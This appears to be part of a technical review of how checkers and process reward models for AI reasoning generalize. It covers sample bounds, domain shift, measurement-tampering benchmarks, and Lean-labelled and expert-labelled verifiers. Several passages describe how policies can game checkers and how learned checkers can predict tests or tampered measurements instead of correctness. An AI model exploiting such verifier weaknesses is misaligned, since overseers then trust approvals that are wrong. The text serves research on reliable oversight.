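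Their weakest goal is called simple verification. Problems and solutions come from one fixed distribution, and an oracle marks the first faulty step in each training solution. The checker should be wrong on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same distribution. If H is finite, it is enough to have

```
m  =  (1/ε) · ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) )
```

labeled solutions, where δ is the chance that training produces a worse checker than promised. The proof eliminates bad candidates, as in the classical theory: one with an error rate above ε gets all m training solutions right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, m is about 1,700. If no candidate is perfect, the learner again needs far more examples, about 350,000 with the constants in the proof.

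This guarantee can fail in ordinary use. Suppose the checker marks step four as wrong, and the policy rewrites it until the checker accepts. Because of the checker's own feedback, the final solution no longer comes from the training distribution. If each wrong attempt independently has a 1% chance of acceptance, a policy that makes 100 wrong attempts gets at least one accepted 63% of the time.

Trustable verification is a stronger goal. The problems still come from a fixed distribution, but the solutions can come from anywhere. On all but a fraction ε of problems, the checker must accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one.

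The same formula applies here, with m now counting problems, as long as each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data include all of them. The learner can then produce the beginnings of wrong solutions itself, by following a correct solution up to some point and adding a step that no correct solution takes there. If a problem has one correct solution of ten steps, with 1,000 possible steps at each point, there are 9,990 such beginnings. Every wrong solution to that problem starts with one of them, so a checker that rejects them all will reject every wrong solution to that problem.

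Programming tasks don't meet this condition. For example, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` is one of many correct ways to find the second-largest distinct number, and a learner that treated it as the only one would label all the others as incorrect.

When there are many correct solutions, the training data may contain just one of them per problem, chosen at random, and no wrong solutions at all. Balcan and colleagues then ask for a checker that never accepts a wrong solution and, on most problems, accepts at least a share 1 − η of the correct ones. Their algorithm accepts a solution only if every candidate that fits the training data accepts it. The number of examples it needs grows with |H| itself, not with its logarithm:

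```
m  =  (1/(η·ε)) · ( |H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) )
```

With η = 10% and the other numbers as before, that is about 700 million solutions.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on |H| in general. Suppose all possible solutions fall into a million groups, and candidate i rejects group i and accepts everything else. Exactly one group is wrong, but the learner sees only correct solutions. After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen. To accept half of the correct solutions, the checker has to accept about 250,000 of these unseen groups, and the probability that the wrong group is among them is about a third.

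This is a worst case, and some classes are much easier. If each candidate is a list of permitted inference rules, 20 possible rules give about a million candidates, but the learner only has to collect the rules that appear in correct solutions, so the requirement is again logarithmic in |H|. A checker of algebra might resemble such a list, but a checker of medical advice probably could not.

A checker that judges solutions from a new policy needs trustable verification, because simple verification covers only solutions like those in training. But even trustable verification assumes that the problems come from the same distribution as in training. A checker that moves from programs to clinical trials gets new problems as well as new solutions, so none of these theorems applies.

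### An oracle that answers during training

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. The checker judges solutions one at a time, in any order and from any source, and after each verdict the oracle reveals the first faulty step. The theory counts soundness mistakes, where the checker accepts a wrong step, and completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one.

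A checker can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates the checker makes at most 19 mistakes, however the solutions arise. If the checker must never accept a wrong step, the limit can be as high as 999,999. The general bound in the paper shows how fast this number falls if the developer tolerates a few soundness mistakes:

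| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on all mistakes, for a million candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

So insisting on perfection is extremely expensive, and allowing a single wrong acceptance removes most of the cost.

The method requires an oracle that labels what the policy writes in response to this particular checker. Balcan and colleagues prove that training instead on stored records of the policy working with a perfect checker, though convenient, is not enough in general. Their example is a policy that behaves normally until the checker rejects a correct step, and then often proposes one particular wrong step. A perfect checker never rejects a correct step, so that wrong step almost never appears in the records.

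In this example, a learner with m records must either reject a substantial share of correct work or accept wrong solutions at a rate of about d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class. With a live oracle, the rate of accepting wrong solutions is about 1/m. If d is 1,000 and m is 100,000, the rates are 1% and 0.001%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

If each training problem has only a few correct solutions, the developer can store them all and use them to answer the checker's queries, instead of running a live oracle. Either way, the training covers what a policy might do on problems that have an oracle, and the guarantee again applies to new problems from the same distribution.

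### The standard bound for a change of domain

The best-known result about changing domains is from Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out the terms for limited data, it is

```
target error  ≤  source error  +  ½·d  +  λ
```

The source is the domain that supplied the training data, and the target is the new one. The term ½·d compares how often two rules in the class disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. It is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error rates that any single rule in the class achieves.

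Here are three invented cases for a checker with a 5% error rate on programs:

| Change | Source error | ½·d | λ | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, same tasks | 5% | 5% | 4% | 14% |
| Harder programs | 5% | 20% | 8% | 33% |
| Medical advice | 5% | 45% | 15% | 65% |

The last limit is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin flip. Even the 14% limit in the first row may not guarantee a useful checker. If only 10% of the new policy's programs are correct, a checker that rejects every program has an error rate of 10%, which is within that limit.

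For a large neural network, ½·d is likely to be close to 1. Such a network can easily distinguish a program from a paragraph of medical advice, so it can probably represent two rules that agree on every program and disagree on every piece of advice. One such pair is enough to make ½·d equal to 1, which puts the limit above 100%.

A developer can estimate d from unlabeled examples of both domains, but estimating λ requires correct verdicts in the target domain, which the developer does not have. Most users of the bound assume that λ is small, meaning that one rule works well in both domains, but for a checker of programs and clinical trials, whether such a rule exists is most of what they wanted to find out.

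A checker's low error rate on programs does not, by itself, guarantee anything about how it will do on medical advice. But this doesn't prove that transfer will fail, because the bound is an upper limit for the worst rule and the worst pair of domains that fit the numbers. A real checker may do far better.

### What VeriBound proves

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to do better for one kind of checker. They consider process reward models whose training labels come from Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. Other researchers had observed that such checkers also improve at judging ordinary reasoning, and *VeriBound* offers a theoretical explanation. Its main theorem has roughly this form:

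```
error on new tasks  ≤  training error  +  Δ  +  D  +  2·D·L  +  S
```

Δ is the share of steps that the formal tools label wrongly, which should be tiny. S collects terms that shrink with more training data, and L limits how sharply the checker's score can change between similar steps. D is the total variation distance between the training steps and the new ones. It is 0 if every step is equally common in both and 1 if no step occurs in both.

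D causes the same problem as d, but a worse one, because it ignores similarity in meaning. A step in a formal logic exercise and a sentence of medical advice are practically never the same text, so D is close to 1 and the limit is again above 100%. Even if D were only 0.3, with L = 1 the two terms containing D would add 90 percentage points. More training data cannot help. The paper's theorem about sample size applies only if the developer tolerates an increase in error greater than Δ + D + 2·D·L. The abstract omits this condition.

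Rahman and Alsharari's proof also relies on the unstated assumption that the same step always has the same correct label. It needs this assumption because D compares only how common each step is in the two domains, not whether the step is correct there. But "So n is even" can be right in one solution and wrong in another, depending on what came before. In the bound from Ben-David and colleagues, λ accounts for such conflicts, but *VeriBound* has no corresponding term.

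The experiments don't support the theorem, because the figures Rahman and Alsharari report are not values of the theorem's bound. The theorem adds D to several terms that can't be negative, so the bound must be at least 0.30 when D = 0.30, but they report 0.252. As D rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the bound should rise by at least 0.25, but their figures rise by 0.084. They also give no method for measuring D.

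The only guarantee left is the familiar one that a small change in the tasks causes a small change in the error rate. Experiments would have to show whether a checker trained on formal proofs can judge informal ones.

### The same checker with fewer correct answers

A checker can become much less useful in a new domain without getting any worse at its job. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, both before and after the move. Its balanced accuracy is 85% throughout. All that changes is the share of answers that are correct, perhaps because the tasks are harder. Out of 1,000 answers:

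| | Half are correct | 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 500 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 19% |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 11% | 0.7% |

A user who has learned to trust the checker's approval would now be wrong four times out of five. Weak public tests had the same effect on the TACO contest problems, where the policy rarely succeeded and most of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. For 82% of its approvals to be correct again, the checker would have to accept only about 1% of wrong answers instead of 20%. Its rejections, though, have become more reliable.

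The developer can detect this failure without an oracle, which makes it easier to handle than most. If p is the share of answers that are correct, the checker accepts 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) of all answers, which is 55% when half are correct and 23.5% when 5% are. A developer who sees the acceptance rate fall to 23.5% can solve for p and work out that only 19% of the accepted answers are likely to be correct.

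The calculation is valid only if the checker still accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones in the new domain. If it accepts only 10% of wrong answers there, the same acceptance rate means that about 17% of all answers are correct, and about 65% of the accepted ones. The acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Two rules that fit the same verdicts

Those rates may change because training on an oracle's verdicts does not determine which rule the checker learns. Both "this program is correct" and "this program would pass the tests" could fit the data. If the tests' verdicts on the training programs are all correct, the two rules give the same verdicts on those programs, and no amount of training data of the same kind can distinguish between them.

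If the tests make mistakes, training rewards a checker for predicting test results instead of judging whether the code is correct. For example, if no test contains repeated values, a checker loses points for recognizing the bug that repeated values expose in `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

In a domain with no tests, "the tests would pass this" has no clear meaning. The checker will still produce a verdict, but it may rely on whatever features predicted a pass in training, such as tidy structure or a confident explanation.

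This problem is a version of the one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The people train the system to report whether the diamond is safe, using cases they can judge themselves. The system could learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or to predict what a person would conclude from the camera. Both rules give the right answers in training, but they give different answers when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and by then the people can't tell which rule the system learned.

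In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into an experiment with four datasets. In one, each item is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that holds a diamond. The three measurements are the hardness of the hardest object, the shine of the shiniest, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three measurements suggest it is still there, for example because a rock of equal hardness has replaced it and other code has overwritten the remaining two measurements.

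The learner gets a trusted set of simple programs, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes don't. It never gets the true labels for the untrusted set. The score is the probability that the learner rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50%.

Another dataset almost exactly matches the situation of a checker trained on unit tests. A problem asks for a function that adds two numbers, and the tests are `add(1, 1) == 2` and `add(2, 2) == 4`. The function `return 2 * x` passes both and is wrong. The trusted set consists of functions of at most four lines. Among the longer, untrusted functions, 40% are correct and 5% are wrong but pass every test. So on 5% of the untrusted functions, a checker that judged correctness perfectly would give a different verdict from one that perfectly predicted the test results.

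On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. In one of the more successful ones, Roger and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize cases where the measurements disagree with each other, and then used it to flag tampering where they agree. The same probe did best on a dataset of stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, though it was far from perfect. On that dataset, some probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 50%, because they had learned something that tended to give the wrong answer even though their training labels were perfectly clean.

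On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines, and a probe trained on the true labels did much better. This is discouraging because function correctness is the most realistic of the four datasets. But the model had only 2 billion parameters and wasn't good at predicting the test results, so a stronger one might do better. Roger and colleagues also note that some of their techniques need failed tampering attempts to leave strong evidence, which they don't in this dataset.

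*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced "quirky" models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes research on them as finding that linear probes can recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its output is wrong. A checker that has learned to predict the tests may therefore still contain information about whether the program is correct. But a developer has to train or choose a probe, and if the only labels are test results, the same two rules fit the probe's training data.

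Ordinary methods for adapting to a new domain don't solve this. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that earlier methods all fail when a misleading feature matches the label completely in training. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that some classifiers that fit the training data perfectly then rely on the misleading feature. Both papers propose training several classifiers that agree on the labeled data but disagree on unlabeled data from the new domain.

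This suggests a way to choose a checker using only a few expert verdicts. A developer could train two checkers that both reproduce the test results but disagree as much as possible on a set of clinical-trial designs, then ask experts about some of the disputed designs. If one of the two checkers is always right, and each expert verdict is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five verdicts favors the better checker about 94% of the time. In practice, both checkers might be bad, and the experts' mistakes might not be independent. Still, choosing between two checkers takes far fewer verdicts than training one from scratch.

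### Training on easy problems and judging hard ones

Moving to harder tasks of the same kind is a milder change than moving to a new domain, and researchers can measure its effects because the oracle still works on the harder tasks. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained policies and checkers on levels 1 to 3, with labels for each solution step, and tested them on 500 problems from all levels. Training also used questions from levels 4 and 5, but without their answers.

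In the main experiment, the checker served as a reward for further training of a 7-billion-parameter policy. For the hard questions, the checker was the only source of reward. The published percentages imply that the test contained 262 hard problems, so the results convert to counts:

| Training of the policy | Hard problems solved, human step labels | Hard problems solved, automatic step labels |
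|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions to easy problems | 32 (12.2%) | 39 (14.9%) |
| Then reinforcement learning with the answer key, easy questions | 37 (14.1%) | 40 (15.3%) |
| Then reinforcement learning with the key and the checker, all questions | 39 (14.9%) | 42 (16.0%) |

The checker and the extra hard questions together added two correct answers on the hard problems in each column, which is too few to distinguish from chance. They added seven or eight correct answers on the easy problems.

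Sun and colleagues emphasize that their best policy, trained with answers to easy problems only, scored 34.0% on the whole test, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels. The difference is five problems, and the policy improved mostly on easy ones. With a different training algorithm, adding the hard questions lowered the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28, fewer than after imitation alone. The checker may have rewarded wrong solutions to hard problems, although other causes are possible.

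Using the checker to choose among finished answers worked better. When a 34-billion-parameter policy wrote 1,024 answers to each problem, voting weighted by the checker's scores reached 52.5% on the whole test. An unweighted majority vote over 256 answers reached at most 46.0% after training on easy problems. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting had a larger advantage on the harder problems.

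A second experiment used programs. The checker learned from test results on the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of coding problems, and then chose among 16 programs for each harder problem. For the 34-billion-parameter models, the number of problems solved was:

| Problems | One program, no choice | Best of 16, chosen by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory (100) | 21 | 30 |
| Interview (300) | 10 | 32 |
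| Competition (100) | 0 | 3 |

The checker was clearly useful on the interview problems, which were harder than anything it had trained on. The three competition problems are weak evidence either way, because the policy rarely writes a correct program for the checker to find.

These experiments score the checker by how much the chosen answers improve, not by how often it was right on easy and hard problems, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how much the 90% and the 20% in the earlier example would change. The policies were also very weak by current standards. *Aletheia* provides newer and more direct evidence. Its best checker was less accurate on near misses but still right about twice as often as guessing.

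Models that solve problems themselves also seem to cope well with tasks harder than those they were trained on. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy data gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard data did, though the figure may start to fall when the difference in difficulty is large. The paper warns that a model may have memorized the answers to some hard questions, since the tests were public.

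Easy and hard competition problems use the same notation, an arithmetic error is an error at every level, and a single rule could in principle judge them all. In the domain-adaptation bound, this means λ is small and d is moderate. When a checker moves from formal proofs to English, much of the logic stays the same but the notation changes, so there is less reason to expect the same result.

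## From formal proof checkers to proofs in ordinary language

Lean cannot check a proof written in English, but Lean and similar tools can supply labels for training a checker that does. Two recent projects try this. The first trains the checker on formal text and then applies it to prose. The second trains the checker on prose from the start and uses a formal tool only to label which steps are correct.

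### How a solver labels a single step

The first project is FoVer, from *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It labels reasoning steps using Z3 and Isabelle, the two tools that the theorem in *VeriBound* is about.

Suppose a logic problem states that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. The question is whether C follows. A language model answers yes, in two steps:

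```
Step 1:   A → B  and  A,   therefore B
Step 2:   B  and  A → B,   therefore C
```

To test a step, Z3 searches for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For step 1, A would have to be true and B false, but then the premise "A implies B" would be false. No such case exists, so the step is correct. For step 2, Z3 finds such a case. If B is true and C is false, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. The step is wrong because it cites "A implies B" instead of "B implies C".

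The final answer is still right, so grading against an answer key would have marked the whole solution correct. Labeling steps by sampling continuations would probably have marked step 2 correct too, since the solution has already reached the correct conclusion by then.

Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labeled steps, half of them wrong. Z3 labeled 20,000 steps from a formal-logic dataset, and Isabelle labeled 20,000 from formal proofs about school-level word problems. Two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the steps. The researchers then trained each model to answer "correct" or "incorrect" for every step.

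They tested the resulting checkers on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in ordinary language in which people have marked the first wrong step. They measured AUROC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. They also used the checkers to choose among seven solutions to each problem.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training | Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training |
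|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, AUROC | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Best of 7, logic problems | 48.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 56.6% |
| Best of 7, mathematics problems | 53.0% → 54.7% | 64.8% → 66.2% |

The gain of almost ten points on ProcessBench is good evidence that some of what the checker learns from formal notation carries over to English. The best-of-7 gains are much smaller, and only the ones in mathematics are statistically significant. One possible reason is that Kamoi and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one false alarm is enough to give a good solution a low score.

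Training on formal labels may cause some of these false alarms. One problem is to find the integer x that satisfies 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. A solution correctly derives 4.2 < x < 5.44, with 5.444… rounded to 5.44. The rounding is harmless because x is 5 either way, but training lowered the checker's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

The table compares the trained models with the same models before training, so some of the gain may come from practice at labeling steps, which other labels could also have provided.

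### Pairing each sentence with a line of Lean

A FoVer checker is trained without prose proofs but is then used to judge them. *LeanPRM* removes this mismatch. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave a language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a theorem to prove. The model wrote the whole proof in one pass. Each step consisted of a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a matching line of Lean.

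The model that wrote the proofs got no feedback from Lean, because with feedback it would have fixed its mistakes or abandoned the proof, and a checker needs those mistakes to learn from. The model also wasn't told to make mistakes, so its errors are ones a capable model makes when it attempts a correct proof.

Lean then went through the finished proof. Every step before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones got "incorrect". The checker trains on the sentences and their labels, without the Lean code.

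In one published example, the theorem is that for any bound N there is a number n above N with a certain divisibility property. The proof uses n = 1, which cannot exceed every N. Lean rejects step 4, which is meant to show that 1 is greater than N. Step 5 is a true statement about the number 1, but it is also labeled incorrect because it comes after the failed step.

A Lean line can also fail when the mathematics is correct. A sentence in another proof correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but its Lean line failed because it referred to the library's theorem for this fact in a form that the installed version did not accept.

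A second model call therefore read Lean's error message and sorted the failures. If only the syntax was wrong, the model could patch the line once without changing the mathematics, and the proof was kept if it then compiled. Otherwise, the model assigned the failure to one of ten classes, six mathematical (such as a missing case) and four formal (such as a misapplied library theorem). It also discarded proofs in which the prose and the Lean code described different arguments.

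After further filtering, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, none of them labeled by people. Of these proofs, 4,264 had at least one step labeled as incorrect.

### The reward, with an example

The checker reasons in writing, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Training then uses this reward:

```
r  =  0.7 · R_step  +  0.3 · (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

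if the proof contains an error:   R_step = R_c · R_i
if it does not:                   R_step = 1 if every step is marked correct, otherwise 0
```

R_c is the share of correct steps that the checker marks correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. For a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect, some possible rewards are:

| Steps marked incorrect | R_c | R_i | r |
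|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.825 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the checker finds the error one step late. R_step is 1 × ½ = 0.5 and the verdict is right, so r is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because R_step multiplies R_c by R_i, a checker that gives all six steps the same label gets no reward for its step labels.

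A checker that reports an error in a flawless proof earns 0, because R_step is 0 and the overall verdict is wrong. So if a checker trained this way is too strict, the labels are a more likely cause than the reward.

### Lean's labels against human labels

The main comparison is between versions of Qwen3-4B, each trained for 500 updates with the same settings. One version learned from LeanPRM. Another learned from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A third was not trained to check and was rewarded only for solving problems.

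| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K | Trained to solve | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 48.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 33.6 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 52.4 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 41.5 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs not used in training, and the checker gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The figures for Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which contain competition-level proofs, are balanced accuracies. PRMBench measures how often the checker finds the first error. The ProcessBench figure is an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

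The rise from 48.2 to 74.7 is the main result, but it is also the least independent one, because the same pipeline and the same Claude models produced the benchmark and the training data. The benchmark also has its own conventions. For example, if a proof stops before it reaches its conclusion, the last step counts as incorrect even if the step is true. The LeanPRM checker had a chance to learn this convention in training, unlike the PRM800K checker.

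The leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench are more convincing. The untrained model's 37.1 on Hard2Verify is worse than guessing, probably because answers in the wrong format count as wrong, so the gap between it and the trained checkers exaggerates what they learned about proofs. The LeanPRM checker scored 66.4% on IMO-GradingBench, still well behind four commercial models that scored between 80.7% and 85.4% without special training for the task. But it is a very small model that a developer could run cheaply.

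On ProcessBench, the checker trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 8.1 points higher than the LeanPRM checker, which barely improves on the untrained model. PRM800K has an advantage because it contains short solutions similar to those in ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from a difference in standards. Lean rejects any step without adequate support, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid.

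They have not tested this explanation directly, but a separate, longer training run fits it. Over three checkpoints of that run, the number of steps the checker flagged too early rose from 158 to 379. At the end of the run, the checker scored higher than the 500-update version on the other four benchmarks but lower on ProcessBench, at 72.6.

FoVer's large gain on ProcessBench doesn't contradict this, because it is measured in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If training lowers every step's score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more of the correct steps fall below the threshold and are marked incorrect, which lowers F1.

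Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used the checkers for best-of-N selection on IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 olympiad-level problems. With 16 proofs to choose from, the LeanPRM checker picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice and 33.2% for the PRM800K checker. The PRM800K checker accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its choice was nearly random.

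An improvement of 3.5 points is about one extra correct proof over 30 problems, which is disappointing for a checker with a balanced accuracy of 66%. One possible reason is that some problems had no correct proof among the 16. Another is that the checker can distinguish hard problems from easy ones, which raises its accuracy over the whole benchmark but does not help it choose between two proofs of the same theorem.

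### Noise in the formal labels

The label on each English sentence comes from Lean's check of the corresponding Lean code, so it can be wrong. To find out how often, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another Claude model, Opus 5, read 100 proofs from the unfiltered collection without seeing the labels. It gave 99 usable answers. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect.

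A formal proof compiles only if all of it is valid, but it can fail to compile for many reasons unrelated to the argument. Compiling is therefore firmer evidence than failing to compile, which is the opposite of how unit tests work.

In a second audit, the same judge rated 30 flagged steps from each of six classes. It rated between 77% and 93% of the steps sound in each of the four formal classes, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was in one of those classes. They kept the two largest mathematical classes, although the judge rated 43% of the flagged steps sound in each.

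If each class is weighted by its share of the failures, about 64% of the flagged steps in the audited classes were sound before filtering and 43% afterwards, so the remaining labels are still very noisy. The judge may have missed some real errors, since it belongs to the same family of models as the writer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues believe that most of the disputed steps are good mathematics but failed for formal reasons, and that the sorting model put them in the wrong class. The checker loses reward for accepting such steps, which could also help explain why it is too strict on ProcessBench.

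Any system that translates between English and Lean risks the opposite mistake, in which the Lean code is valid but the English argument is not. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean to give the students feedback. Its designers had to keep it from silently repairing flawed arguments while translating. In LeanPRM, the sorting model compares the prose with the Lean code, and only one of the 52 proofs was disputed, which suggests that this kind of error is rare.

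The wording of a proof can also reveal its label. In the proof that proposes n = 1, the writer describes step 4 as "the weak point of this attempted construction". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed proofs whose failing step contained phrases such as "does not follow", but this one is among their published training examples. A checker could learn to look for such admissions, but that would not help it catch errors from a policy that is confidently wrong.

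### Proof style or proof content

The most important missing experiment is a control in which a language model labels the same proofs without Lean. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with final answers, while LeanPRM contains proofs. The LeanPRM checker may have done better than the PRM800K checker on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench because of Lean's labels, or because it was trained on proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

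In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a deliberately silly rule that ignores a proof's reasoning on a well-known set of AI-written proofs. The rule accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a line of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time, more often than two language models. It did this well because models are bad at geometry, and the models that write the best proofs happen to separate sections with dashes.

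They also trained a checker on proofs with human labels, then tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of them right and half wrong:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that are correct | 22.9% | 54.0% |
| Correct proofs accepted | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Accepted solutions with the right answer | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with the right answer accepted | 67.4% | 17.2% |

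The checker improved greatly on proofs. On the numerical problems, it became much stricter without becoming noticeably better at telling right from wrong. The last two rows imply that its balanced accuracy fell from about 62% to 53%. Some of the rejections may have been fair, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the checker mostly learned to recognize the style of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, and to accept less often. LeanPRM has no comparable test with numerical answers.

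*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to the missing control, and it uses no formal tool. Three language models gave five judgements on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous judgements. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 30 combinations audited. In the combinations they kept, the models' labels matched people's labels 94.3% of the time.

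Training on about 20,000 of these proofs raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter checker from 71.6% to 76.8%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter checker from 72.5% to 82.4%. So developers can train a useful proof checker from language models' judgments. These results can't be compared directly with LeanPRM's because the base models and tests are different. Requiring unanimity also removes the proofs that are hardest for models to judge, which Lean can still label. This may be Lean's main advantage as models start to write proofs that other models cannot reliably assess.

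### Solving does not teach checking

The solver in the comparison above got much better at mathematics, raising its accuracy on new problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a checker, though, it scored the same as the untrained model on LeanPRM-Bench and lower on the other four benchmarks. The LeanPRM checker therefore learned more than general practice at mathematics would have taught it.

An earlier study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only to solve problems and found that its ProcessBench score rose with its accuracy, sometimes faster. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two strong reasoning models not trained on step labels, scored 83.5 and 83.7, while the best specially trained process reward model in their comparison scored 78.3.

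The models' different starting points probably explain much of the difference. Feng and colleagues began with a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length, whereas Qwen3-4B already had and scored 74.3 on ProcessBench before further training. Learning to reason may teach a model to check up to a certain level, after which more practice at solving problems doesn't improve its checking. If so, the claim would apply only to models that can already reason, but those are the ones developers now use.

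Feng and colleagues also found that this kind of checking is weak on hard problems. They had QwQ-32B check 64 of its own solutions to each problem and reported counts for the 12 problems that were hardest for it. Only 18 of those 768 solutions were right. The model accepted 174 solutions, of which 6 were right. It accepted a third of its correct solutions and 22% of its wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 55%. This is close to what Xu and colleagues found when models looked for errors in their own olympiad solutions.

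### DeepSeekMath-V2: a second model checks the criticisms

A proof checker can be trained without a formal oracle if experts can provide the first labels. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gathered 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a language model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

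The checker writes a list of problems with the proof and then gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward at first was:

```
R_format · ( 1 − |s′ − s| )
```

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. This reward has a weakness, which is that it does not depend on the criticisms. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it omits a case. A checker that gives it 0 because of an imaginary sign error still earns the full reward.

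So Shao and colleagues had experts grade the criticisms as well, and used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the proof and the criticism and estimates whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. The checker's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so a criticism that invents a sign error now earns little or no reward.

The average grade of the checker's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs were as accurate as before. This suggests that training with the meta-verifier improved the criticisms but had little effect on the scores. The true improvement may be smaller, though, because the meta-verifier gave the grades and the checker had been trained to get high grades from it.

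The checker then served as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also has to assess its own proof in the checker's format. With s as the checker's score for the proof, s′ as the policy's score for itself, and m as the grade for its self-assessment, the reward is:

```
R_format · ( 0.76 · s  +  0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m )
```

A correct proof that the policy rates as correct can earn 1. A flawed proof with s = 0 earns up to 0.24 if the policy reports the flaw, and nothing if it rates the proof as complete. This rewards the policy for finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes. Shao and colleagues added this part of the reward because the policy had tended to label its proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found faults.

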